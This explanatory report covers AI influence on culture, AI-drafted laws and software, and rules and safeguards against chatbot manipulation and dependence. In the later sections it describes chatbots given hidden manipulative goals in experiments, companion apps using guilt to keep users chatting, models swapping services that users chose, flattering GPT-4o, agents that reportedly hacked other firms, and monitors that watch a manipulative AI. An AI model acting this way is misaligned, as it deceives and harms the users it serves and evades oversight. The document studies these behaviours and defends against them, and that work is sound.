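Stories matter most to Harari, who thinks people cooperate by believing the same ones. For AI stories to have that power, people must be willing to read them, and some experiments suggest they would be. In 2024, the philosophers Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked non-experts to distinguish poems by famous poets from ChatGPT's imitations. The participants did slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, participants rated the imitations higher, probably because they were easier to understand. But people gave a poem lower ratings when the researchers told them that AI had written it.

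Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared excerpts that trained writers and AI models wrote in the style of award-winning authors. Expert readers clearly preferred the human excerpts to those from an ordinary chatbot given instructions, but they preferred the AI excerpts after the team had trained a model on an author's complete works. The excerpts were a few hundred words long, so the result doesn't show that the model could hold a reader's attention through a whole novel.

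Deezer, a French music streaming company, reported in November 2025 that it was receiving more than 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about a third of all its new music. These tracks made up only about 0.5 percent of streams, and Deezer considered up to 70 percent of those fraudulent, because people were using bots to play the songs and collect royalties. If the full 70 percent were fraudulent, human plays of AI tracks would make up about 0.15 percent of all streams. In a survey Deezer commissioned, 97 percent of people couldn't pick out the AI songs in a short listening test.

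The problem for AI musicians in 2025, as for campaign chatbots, was therefore finding an audience. People mostly listen to artists they already know or to whatever comes next on a playlist. AI music could quickly gain an audience if a streaming service chose to fill its playlists with music it didn't have to pay artists for, and listeners might not notice.

### When models learn from text they have influenced

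Harari predicts that culture will drift away from its human sources. The usual proposed mechanism is a feedback loop in which people publish text written with a model's help and companies train their next models on it. Parts of this loop clearly exist, since about a quarter of web pages contain AI text and companies train models on the web. Its effects on culture over time are still theoretical.

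Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, worked out the mathematics in July. In their model, a writer's style is a set of probabilities, such as how often they choose "emphasise" over "stress". At each step, two things happen:

new style = (1 − α) × (old style) + α × [(1 − λ) × (preferred style) + λ × (AI's style)]

new AI style = β × (old AI style) + (1 − β) × (average style of all writers)

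Here α is how quickly writers adapt, λ is how strongly they conform to the AI, and β is how much of its old style the AI keeps when the company retrains it.

Suppose one writer would naturally choose "emphasise" 20 percent of the time and another 60 percent, while the AI chooses it 90 percent of the time. Let λ be 0.5. If the company never retrains the AI, the first writer ends up using the word 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 90 = 55 percent of the time, and the second 75 percent. Both now use it more than they would naturally choose to, and the gap between them has halved from 40 percentage points to 20.

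If the company keeps retraining the AI on what the two writers produce, the AI's own preference gradually disappears. The AI settles at 40 percent, the average of the writers' preferences, and the writers settle at 30 and 50 percent, still 20 points apart. In this model, feedback changes where the writers end up but does not make them any more alike, as long as they conform to the same degree. It also pulls the AI back towards people, which is the opposite of what Harari expects.

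That result depends on each writer having a preferred style that never changes. A teenager who learns to write with a chatbot may have no such preference to return to. If everyone conforms completely (λ = 1), differences between writers disappear. The model also leaves out the ratings that companies use in training, which could keep pushing an AI towards "emphasise" however people write. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations with invented writers, so they have shown only what could follow from their assumptions.

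AI output can also affect later models directly, without people in between. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in Nature in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on text from earlier models lose rare words and unusual content and eventually produce nonsense, which they called model collapse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided this in later experiments by keeping the original human text and adding the new text to it, which is closer to how the web grows.

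Thejaswi and colleagues also argue that writers may conform even when variety is valuable, because the benefits go to them and the loss of variety affects others. A scientist who adopts the standard AI style may get a grant because the reviewers find her application easy to read. Everyone else's reading becomes slightly more monotonous, but she has no reason to take that into account. A group can therefore end up with less variety than its members would want, even if each writer chooses sensibly. In their model, a personalised AI that learns from each writer's own text can preserve some of the differences, but it would have to learn a writer's style before the writer adopted the AI's.

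## AI-written laws and software

Laws and computer programs can affect people who never read them, unlike most of the writing discussed so far. A tenant can lose a deposit because of a clause he has never heard of, and a bank's software can decline a payment from a customer who has never seen its code. An AI system that drafts laws or software could therefore change many people's lives if the few people who review its drafts approve them.

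### How a draft influences the people who approve it

Suppose a council official asks a chatbot for a bylaw on rental scooters. The chatbot proposes a speed limit of 20 km/h, a minimum age of 16, and fines for riders who park badly. The official can change any of this, but if she has no opinion about the minimum age, it will probably stay at 16. Councillors who dislike the speed limit will probably suggest 15 or 25, because the first number they saw was 20. A committee then corrects a wrong cross-reference and lowers the fines. Nobody asks whether the rental companies should pay for badly parked scooters, because the draft doesn't mention it.

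Human drafters have the same power, which is why lobbyists like to give legislators finished text. AI could increase the scale of this influence, since hundreds of councils might get the same suggested minimum age from a few models.

### One bill from prompt to vote

The city council of Porto Alegre in southern Brazil passed what appears to be the country's first law written entirely by AI, according to The Independent. The table shows the law's progress through 2023, based on accounts in The Brasilians, Silicon UK's *Brazilian City Passes Law Drafted By ChatGPT* and Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024).

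| Step | What happened | What a person could change |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Residents complained to councillor Ramiro Rosário about paying for new water meters after thieves took the old ones | Which complaint to act on |
| Prompt (June) | Rosário asked ChatGPT for a law to stop the water department charging owners for stolen meters | The remedy, and who pays |
| Draft | ChatGPT wrote a justification and eight subsections | Any clause, before submitting the bill |
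| Committees | Several committees vetted the text | Wording and scope |
| Vote (October) | The 36-member council passed it unanimously | Whether it passes |
| Mayor | The mayor sanctioned it | Whether to sign |
| In force (23 November) | Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role six days later | The council can still amend or repeal it |

Rosário decided what the law was for, but his 289-character prompt left many details open, such as what counts as proof of theft and how soon the department must replace a meter. Global Voices reports that the text included suggestions from ChatGPT, so it influenced at least the details.

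The people who checked the bill didn't know a chatbot had written it. Rosário said the council would never have voted on it if he had told them, according to Fox News. He had also chosen an easy case, a "purposefully boring" law that he expected to pass, To Vima reported. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence about whether councillors would notice a bad clause in a more complicated bill.

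### Plans in the Emirates and in Washington

On 14 April 2025, the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that will use AI to connect the country's federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, according to Dubai Media Office. The law firm Akin Gump explained in *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025) that the system would track how laws affect society and suggest changes. The government hopes to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent, Dubai Eye 103.8 reported.

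These are plans, so we can't tell from them whether AI has changed the content of any law. But the system would go further than ChatGPT did in Porto Alegre, because it would help decide which laws need changing, a decision Rosário made himself.

ProPublica obtained records of a plan to use Google's Gemini to draft US federal transport rules. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 Department of Transportation staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. Staff would do the rest, which one of them took to mean proofreading. Gemini then produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule. One attendee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part people would have to obey.

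The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said he wanted rules that were "good enough" and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. The rule was still unpublished when ProPublica reported on it, so outsiders couldn't judge what AI had contributed or what staff had corrected. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers, which leaves fewer people to check the drafts.

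Virginia's governor ordered all state agencies to use AI software from the start-up Vulcan Technologies to scan existing regulations for text to streamline, aiming to cut regulation by one third, according to McQue in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* A politician chose the target, but the software can influence which rules agencies consider cutting.

### Parliaments in 2026

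In the US House of Representatives, staff and outside groups draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT, then send them to lawyers at the Office of Legislative Counsel. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, summarised Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials who know the office. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing AI-drafted bills than they would writing them from scratch. If that is typical, the lawyers are changing much of what AI writes.

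They may not be able to keep doing so. The office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments over the previous two-year Congress, equivalent to about 390 bills and 275 amendments for each of its current 78 attorneys. The attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22 percent since the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021).

Staff of the European Parliament have also found mistakes, including AI-written amendments that refer to laws that don't exist, according to TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*. In one case, an AI tool gave a member wrong legal advice that legal experts needed two days to disprove. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but members don't have to do so for speeches or amendments.

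One analysis found AI text in a third of the laws proposed in Norway's legislature, according to The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*. The Economist's own analysis found that AI drafted about one in ten words in British parliamentary debates. As with the scientific papers, a bill may be counted even if AI only polished one paragraph, so these figures don't show who chose the content.

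AI can also influence a law without drafting any of it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes how the British government used a tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes. The sorting took about two hours, followed by 22 hours of expert checks. Those checks averaged about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. If the tool filed an unusual proposal under a broad theme, ministers may never have heard of it.

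But AI can also show legislators something they have missed. In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool that found flaws in draft legislation. These flaws had let online casinos avoid tax, which cost the state about €2 million a month.

### How much code AI writes

In software, AI's share of the text is larger. According to *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its programs in May. Both figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI that writes code.

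Outside estimates also suggest that AI writes a lot of code, though they measure different things. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites an estimate by Daniotti and colleagues that AI generated 29 to 30 percent of American developers' Python functions at the end of 2024. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that AI generated 25 to 45 percent of files, depending on the programming language.

The share of code that an AI writes is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. An engineer might decide how a payment system should handle fraud, then have Claude write 2,000 lines of code to implement it. Or she might ask for "a payment system" and accept whatever rules Claude chooses. Claude's share of the code would be the same in both cases.

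### Which tools the models choose

Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The choice of library or programming language can affect a program's speed and security for years. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 525 Python tasks without naming a library to use. The reference solutions to 305 of the tasks did not use NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, but the models used it in responses to 192 of those 305. NumPy was not necessarily a bad choice for these tasks. The researchers had told the models to use some external library, but they found similar preferences when they changed that instruction.

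Twist and colleagues also asked the models to start five projects for which Python is a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react quickly. The models used Python in 58 percent of cases and never used Rust, a language known for speed and memory safety. They often used a different language from the one they recommended when asked directly for the best choice. However, all eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

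Newer models make different software choices from older ones. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in real software projects. Its most common choice was to write its own code instead of using an existing product. A later edition, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, found that Anthropic's Fable model did this in 21.4 percent of its choices, compared with 11 percent two model generations earlier. When Fable needed a payment service, it chose Stripe every time. A software company could therefore lose customers because a new model chooses differently, even if no programmer has decided against its product.

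Researchers know less about how often programmers follow these choices. An agent can add libraries as part of a larger plan without asking for approval of each one, and few studies have examined which ones it adds, according to *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026). *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers eventually keep only 52 percent of AI suggestions, but a programmer might delete a badly written function and keep the library it used.

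Programmers can usually get coding agents to follow their preferences. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four agents tasks with two equally valid solutions, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no existing code to imitate, all four agents favoured the same solution in each of six pairs. When the existing code consistently used the other solution, they followed it in 359 of 360 trials. When the researchers added a written rule that contradicted the existing code, two of the agents followed the rule and produced working code in 59 of 60 trials.

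A model's defaults therefore matter most in new projects whose owners have no preference or don't know the alternatives. Someone who has never heard of Rust won't ask for it. The official in the scooter example was in the same position when she accepted a minimum age of 16.

*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) hypothesizes that popular tools could become even more dominant if models keep choosing them and later models learn from the resulting code. But *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) found that developers worked in 2.5 more programming languages in the month they adopted Claude Code, up from an average of 0.9. Popular tools could still become more dominant if developers all expand into the same few languages.

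### Do people check what they approve?

People still choose the goals of laws and software drafted by AI, and they can reject the result. Rosário decided to help residents whose meters had been stolen, and an engineer decides that a shop needs a payment page. This is a good reason not to worry about AI changing the main purpose of a draft, but a weaker one for the details, because people control those only if someone checks the draft.

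Automation bias is researchers' term for excessive trust in a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that it leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag. A committee that approves a reference to a law that doesn't exist makes an error of commission. If it never considers charging the scooter companies because the draft doesn't mention them, that resembles an error of omission.

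Explanations from an AI system can make over-reliance worse, but they help when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A lawyer can look up a reference in a minute, but she would have to redo much of the original thinking to find out whether a draft has left out a better remedy. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, so an official drafting a bylaw could list what it should cover before she opens the chatbot.

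Software companies' records show how much checking takes place. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, about 90 percent of its pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review) were labelled as AI-written. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment as before.

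The number of pull requests had roughly tripled (3.1 times), so people commented on about 1.7 times as many (3.1 × 0.21/0.39), while the number without such a comment roughly quadrupled (3.1 × 0.79/0.61). The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse did not rise, which is some evidence that the thinner review did no immediate damage. But reversals are a poor measure of influence, because nobody reverses a change just because another library would have suited the program better.

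Evidence from public projects is less alarming than the headline figures. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 61 percent had no recorded review. But many of these projects may rarely review anything. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, humans helped review about 30 percent of the agents' and 31 percent of the people's, by the paper's counts. About a quarter of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with fewer than 2 percent on the people's work. A developer may also have read an agent's code before submitting it, which would leave no record.

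Giving reviewers an AI assistant doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a controlled study cited by *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews redirected their attention, much as a draft bill directs a committee's attention to the clauses it contains.

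### Text, content and aims

There is good evidence that AI writes much of the text of software, and growing evidence that it does so in parliaments. There is less evidence that AI determines the content. It clearly fills in details that nobody specified, as it did in Porto Alegre and does when it chooses software libraries. The professional analysts in Anthropic's experiment also mostly chose the option their agent had argued for, although both options were defensible. But there is no documented case in which AI chose the purpose of a law that then passed.

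An experiment could directly measure how AI drafts influence the content of bills. Researchers could give 100 legislative drafters the same instructions from a minister and provide half of them, chosen at random, with an AI draft to start from. They could then compare the remedies in the two groups' bills, including any that only the drafters without AI thought of.

None of these cases shows AI pursuing its own aims through a law or a program. The closest is in *The Invisible Hand* (2025), which found that models favour certain providers, such as Google, when they write code, and sometimes replace the service a user had chosen with one from a preferred provider. A model might do this without any plan to help Google, because it had seen more examples of Google's services in its training data. Evidence of an aim would be stronger if the model kept making the switch after the user had forbidden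 it, or tried to hide it. If a company had deliberately trained its model to favour its own services, the aim would be the company's.

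## Rules and safeguards against manipulation and dependence

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and its first two bans concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. These bans could apply to a company that secretly trained its chatbot to favour its own products, or to a companion app that made users feel guilty for leaving, depending mostly on how much harm resulted.

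The European Commission originally proposed to ban only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash past too quickly to notice. The European Parliament pushed to add manipulative and deceptive techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The wider wording matters for chatbots because they work mainly through text that people can read.

### What the ban on manipulation requires

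The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how it interprets the article. A court could still read the law differently. An authority has to establish four things under Article 5(1)(a):

1. Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system in the EU. This covers both the company that made the system and a business that uses it.
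2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to have intended the manipulation. The Commission's examples include a system that learned to manipulate because training on human feedback rewarded it, which is also how chatbots learn to flatter. But incidental manipulation does not count if the company took appropriate precautions.
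3. The techniques aimed to distort people's behaviour materially, or had that effect. They must have appreciably weakened people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define "significant harm". The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and suggests considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injuries are significant, but bruises normally are not. There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm.

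Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. As with the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), a breach requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but an authority does not have to show that the system weakened anyone's ability to make an informed decision. Loneliness is not on the list, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it could still breach Article 5(1)(a).

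Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

### A companion that sulks

Suppose Lena, who is 34, talks to a companion app every evening. At eleven she writes that she is going to bed. The companion replies that it will sit alone in the dark, and she stays for another 20 minutes.

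| Condition | Does the app meet it? |
|---|---|
| AI system supplied in the EU | Yes, if the company offers it there |
| Manipulative technique | Probably, because the guilt is a response to her leaving and gives her no real reason to stay |
| Material distortion of behaviour | Arguable, because she stayed against her own plan but knew what she was doing |
| Significant harm | Probably not on one evening |

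Twenty minutes a night adds up to about 120 hours a year, and the Commission counts cumulative effects. The case against the app would be stronger if Lena slept badly for months, and stronger still if the company could have foreseen this and did nothing.

In the Commission's examples, a companion app could fall under the ban if it makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms such as suicide. An app whose human manner only makes people more engaged is allowed if it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Lena's app is somewhere between these examples, and research gives an authority little help in deciding whether the ban applies. Experiments show that guilt keeps people in a chat, but they don't show that it harms them over months.

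If Lena were 14, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could apply. The Commission warns that human-like design can foster unhealthy attachment in children. It also treats some harms as significant for children even if they might not be for adults.

EU consumer law may be a better tool against the use of guilt itself, because it doesn't require significant harm. An authority only has to show that a commercial practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. The law would also suit the case of the chatbots that sold sponsored e-books, since buying the wrong $7 book is probably not a significant harm.

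### Enforcement in Europe

The two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. As of early December 2026, there still appears to be no public case about manipulation.

The Commission's AI Office has begun to use its powers for other purposes. It made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, about model safety and training-data copyright, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In October it was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

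The lack of cases does not show that companies comply, because the bans are new, harm is difficult to prove, and responsibility is divided. The AI Office supervises a chatbot if the same company made the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most others. The AI Office would therefore probably handle a complaint about ChatGPT, while a national authority would handle one about a small companion app that rents its model. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that there is now a tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers.

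Italy fined the maker of Replika €5 million under privacy law in a case that involved poor age checks, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*.

Other duties under the AI Act apply without proof of harm. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to disclose that they are automated, and AI-generated content has had to carry marks that software can detect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies with the most advanced models must also address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation.

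### Companion rules in China and California

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, deal with dependence more directly. A draft published by the Cyberspace Administration of China in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public in China. Under the draft, companies could not design these services to addict users or replace their social contact. They had to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, let them leave easily, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. They also needed a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to children.

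Regulators often change a draft before it takes effect, so these clauses are better evidence of what the Chinese authorities wanted than of what companies must now do. The clause on leaving would have covered Lena's app without proof of harm. An inspector can also check compliance in a few minutes by saying goodbye to the chatbot, while a company's design goals are much harder to establish.

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not ordinary customer service bots. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is AI. The company must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must by default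 remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

Users who suffer an injury because a company broke the law can sue without waiting for a regulator and claim their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Little is known about compliance so far, and companies don't have to start sending the state annual reports on their crisis referrals until July 2027.

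An early version of the bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent companion chatbots from giving users unpredictable rewards or encouraging them to use the chatbots more, but legislators dropped that requirement. The final law therefore has no specific rule against a chatbot producing hurt-sounding replies when an adult tries to end a conversation. New York has had a similar law since November 2025, which requires reminders at least every three hours for adults as well.

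### What the developers promise

The leading AI companies have also set their own rules, but they disagree about whether persuasion is among the most serious risks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require extra precautions. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause severe harm. The definition does not specify how large a change counts as substantial. Google DeepMind called the threshold exploratory, and its experiments on policy, finance and health are part of the same effort to measure the risk.

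OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion as a category from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and OpenAI had rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium. OpenAI explained that the framework was for severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It argued that many of the problems persuasion poses needed solutions across society, and said it would deal with misuse by banning political manipulation and investigating influence operations.

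This reading is defensible on the evidence so far, since no experiment has found anything close to harm on that scale. But influence on many people can matter even if nobody dies, and a company can more easily neglect a risk before a launch if it no longer tracks it. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o about ten days after the change. The old persuasion tests probably would not have caught the problem, because they measured how well a model could change minds rather than how readily it agreed with people. OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance to its standard pre-release checks. The company must still address harmful manipulation in Europe, even if its own framework does not cover it.

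Anthropic wrote in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive models could be risky, but that researchers did not yet understand this capability well enough to include it in the policy. Anthropic relies more on rules for Claude's behavior. Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses and allows appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant. Anthropic considers it a sign that something has gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. Businesses that build products on Claude may not use it against their users.

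Behavioural rules of this kind address how readily a model tries to manipulate people (its propensity), while DeepMind's threshold concerns how well it can do so (its efficacy). A company needs both, because someone who gets around the safeguards of a model that behaves well by default can still use it to manipulate people effectively. Neither measure protects people from an open model that a campaign has trained to persuade.

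### Warning people during a conversation

Researchers have begun to test protections that work even if the chatbot is trying to manipulate someone. For *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice in October 2026 on subjects such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, such as steering people towards risky investments. After its third reply, about half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. These participants could click on a reply to see the manipulative phrase and the goal it might serve.

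Belief in the statement the chatbot was promoting rose by 15.3 points out of 100 without the warning interface and by 3.3 points with it. People who saw the warnings also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, yet they challenged its motives in fewer than 5 percent of their messages, and 40 percent showed no resistance at all.

The effect is large, but the researchers had the chatbot choose its tactic before each reply and passed that choice to the interface, so the interface didn't have to detect the manipulation itself. No real product would have that advantage. When the researchers had a language model try to identify the tactics from the text alone, its answers barely agreed with those of human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

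The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so a user who stopped believing anything on the screen would look well protected in the results, but would miss good advice in real life. Some participants may have reported less change because the warnings made it obvious what the researchers hoped to find. The study lasted one session, so it didn't test whether people would start to ignore the tags after a week.

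One safeguard is to warn people before they talk to a chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. It explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present one side of an issue. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, chatbots argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced the change in attitudes by about 48 percent on average. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take did not clearly increase the protection.

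The reduction of about half was an average of percentages across many topics, and the pooled reduction in absolute terms was about 2 points out of 100. General trust in AI did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warning did not simply put people off AI. But Orchinik and Rand have not yet tested the warning against a chatbot that gives accurate and useful information, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. People also read the warning just before the conversation. A lesson at school or a notice in an app's settings may have a much smaller effect.

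Warnings did not clearly help in other situations, including buying e-books and writing with a biased assistant. Someone arguing about politics has a position to defend once warned, but a shopper who wants a recommendation may have no alternative in mind.

### A second AI that watches the first

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, May 2026) tested a monitor that could read a conversation but not the chatbot's plans. This "warden" sent the user private advice when it detected possible manipulation, but it could not block anything. Each of the 120 participants made four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal.

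The manipulative AI achieved its goal 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the one it monitored, which is encouraging because users may not have access to the most capable models. It may have succeeded from text alone, where Smith and colleagues' detector failed, because it only had to detect that something was wrong, without identifying the exact tactic.

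But the warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, the share of people who made the appropriate decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, for example, the warden sometimes flagged sound advice about average returns as possible manipulation.

These figures make it possible to estimate when such a warden would be worth having. Let p be the share of conversations in which the AI is manipulative. The warden prevents 35.0 bad decisions per 100 manipulative conversations and spoils 8.6 good ones per 100 honest conversations. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, it breaks even when

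35.0 × p = 8.6 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 0.20. The warden would therefore do more harm than good unless at least one conversation in five was manipulative. That could be true of some sales chatbots, but probably not of a general assistant. The calculation is rough, because 120 people are too few for a precise false-alarm rate and some spoiled decisions were harmless. People who refused the honest coding assistant full access, for instance, often offered to upload the necessary files instead. For access to someone's savings, a few false alarms might be a fair price.

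### Why an AI label does little

The EU's labelling rules require much less of companies than these protections do. A label shows that a machine wrote the text, but not what the machine is trying to achieve. In all four experiments, the AI influenced people without protection even though they knew they were talking to an AI.

In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested whether labels showing who wrote an argument change how persuasive it is. They showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, with a label naming an AI or a human expert as the author, or with no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. The arguments shifted opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels made no clear difference to that shift.

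This makes sense if people respond to the arguments, because a good reason to change a housing policy is just as good when a machine gives it. Disclosure can also backfire. Smith and colleagues cite research in which people felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted after learning of a conflict of interest. Labels are still useful against impersonation like that in the Reddit experiment.

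### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

| Mechanism | Available safeguards | Evidence from tests on people |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by argument | Literacy warnings; instructions to use only accurate information | Warnings reduced political persuasion; accuracy instructions made a chatbot worse at promoting conspiracy theories |
| Manipulation with a hidden goal | Disclosure interfaces; wardens; Article 5 | The interface and the warden worked in single sessions |
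| Flattery | Changes to training; tests before release | Less agreeable chatbots left people less sure they were right |
| Attachment | Less friendly design; reminders that the chatbot is not human | Colder chatbots reduced attachment; no known test of the reminders |
| Compulsive use | Break reminders; easy exits | None known for chatbots |
| Changes in language and stories | Labels and machine-readable marks | None known for variety or vocabulary |
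| AI-written laws and software | Human review; deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Deciding first reduced over-reliance in other tasks |

The best-tested user protections address persuasion and hidden goals, while the Chinese and Californian rules mainly address attachment and compulsive use. The most visible safeguard in those rules is the reminder, but Lena already knows that her companion is software, and a reminder every three hours would miss anyone who opens an app ten times a day for 20 minutes at a time.

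An easy exit is more promising because it removes the pressure to stay, so users don't have to resist it. A company could test this by randomly giving half of its users a companion that simply says goodbye when they do. After six months, the company could compare how well the two groups slept and how many people in each had tried to cut down and failed.
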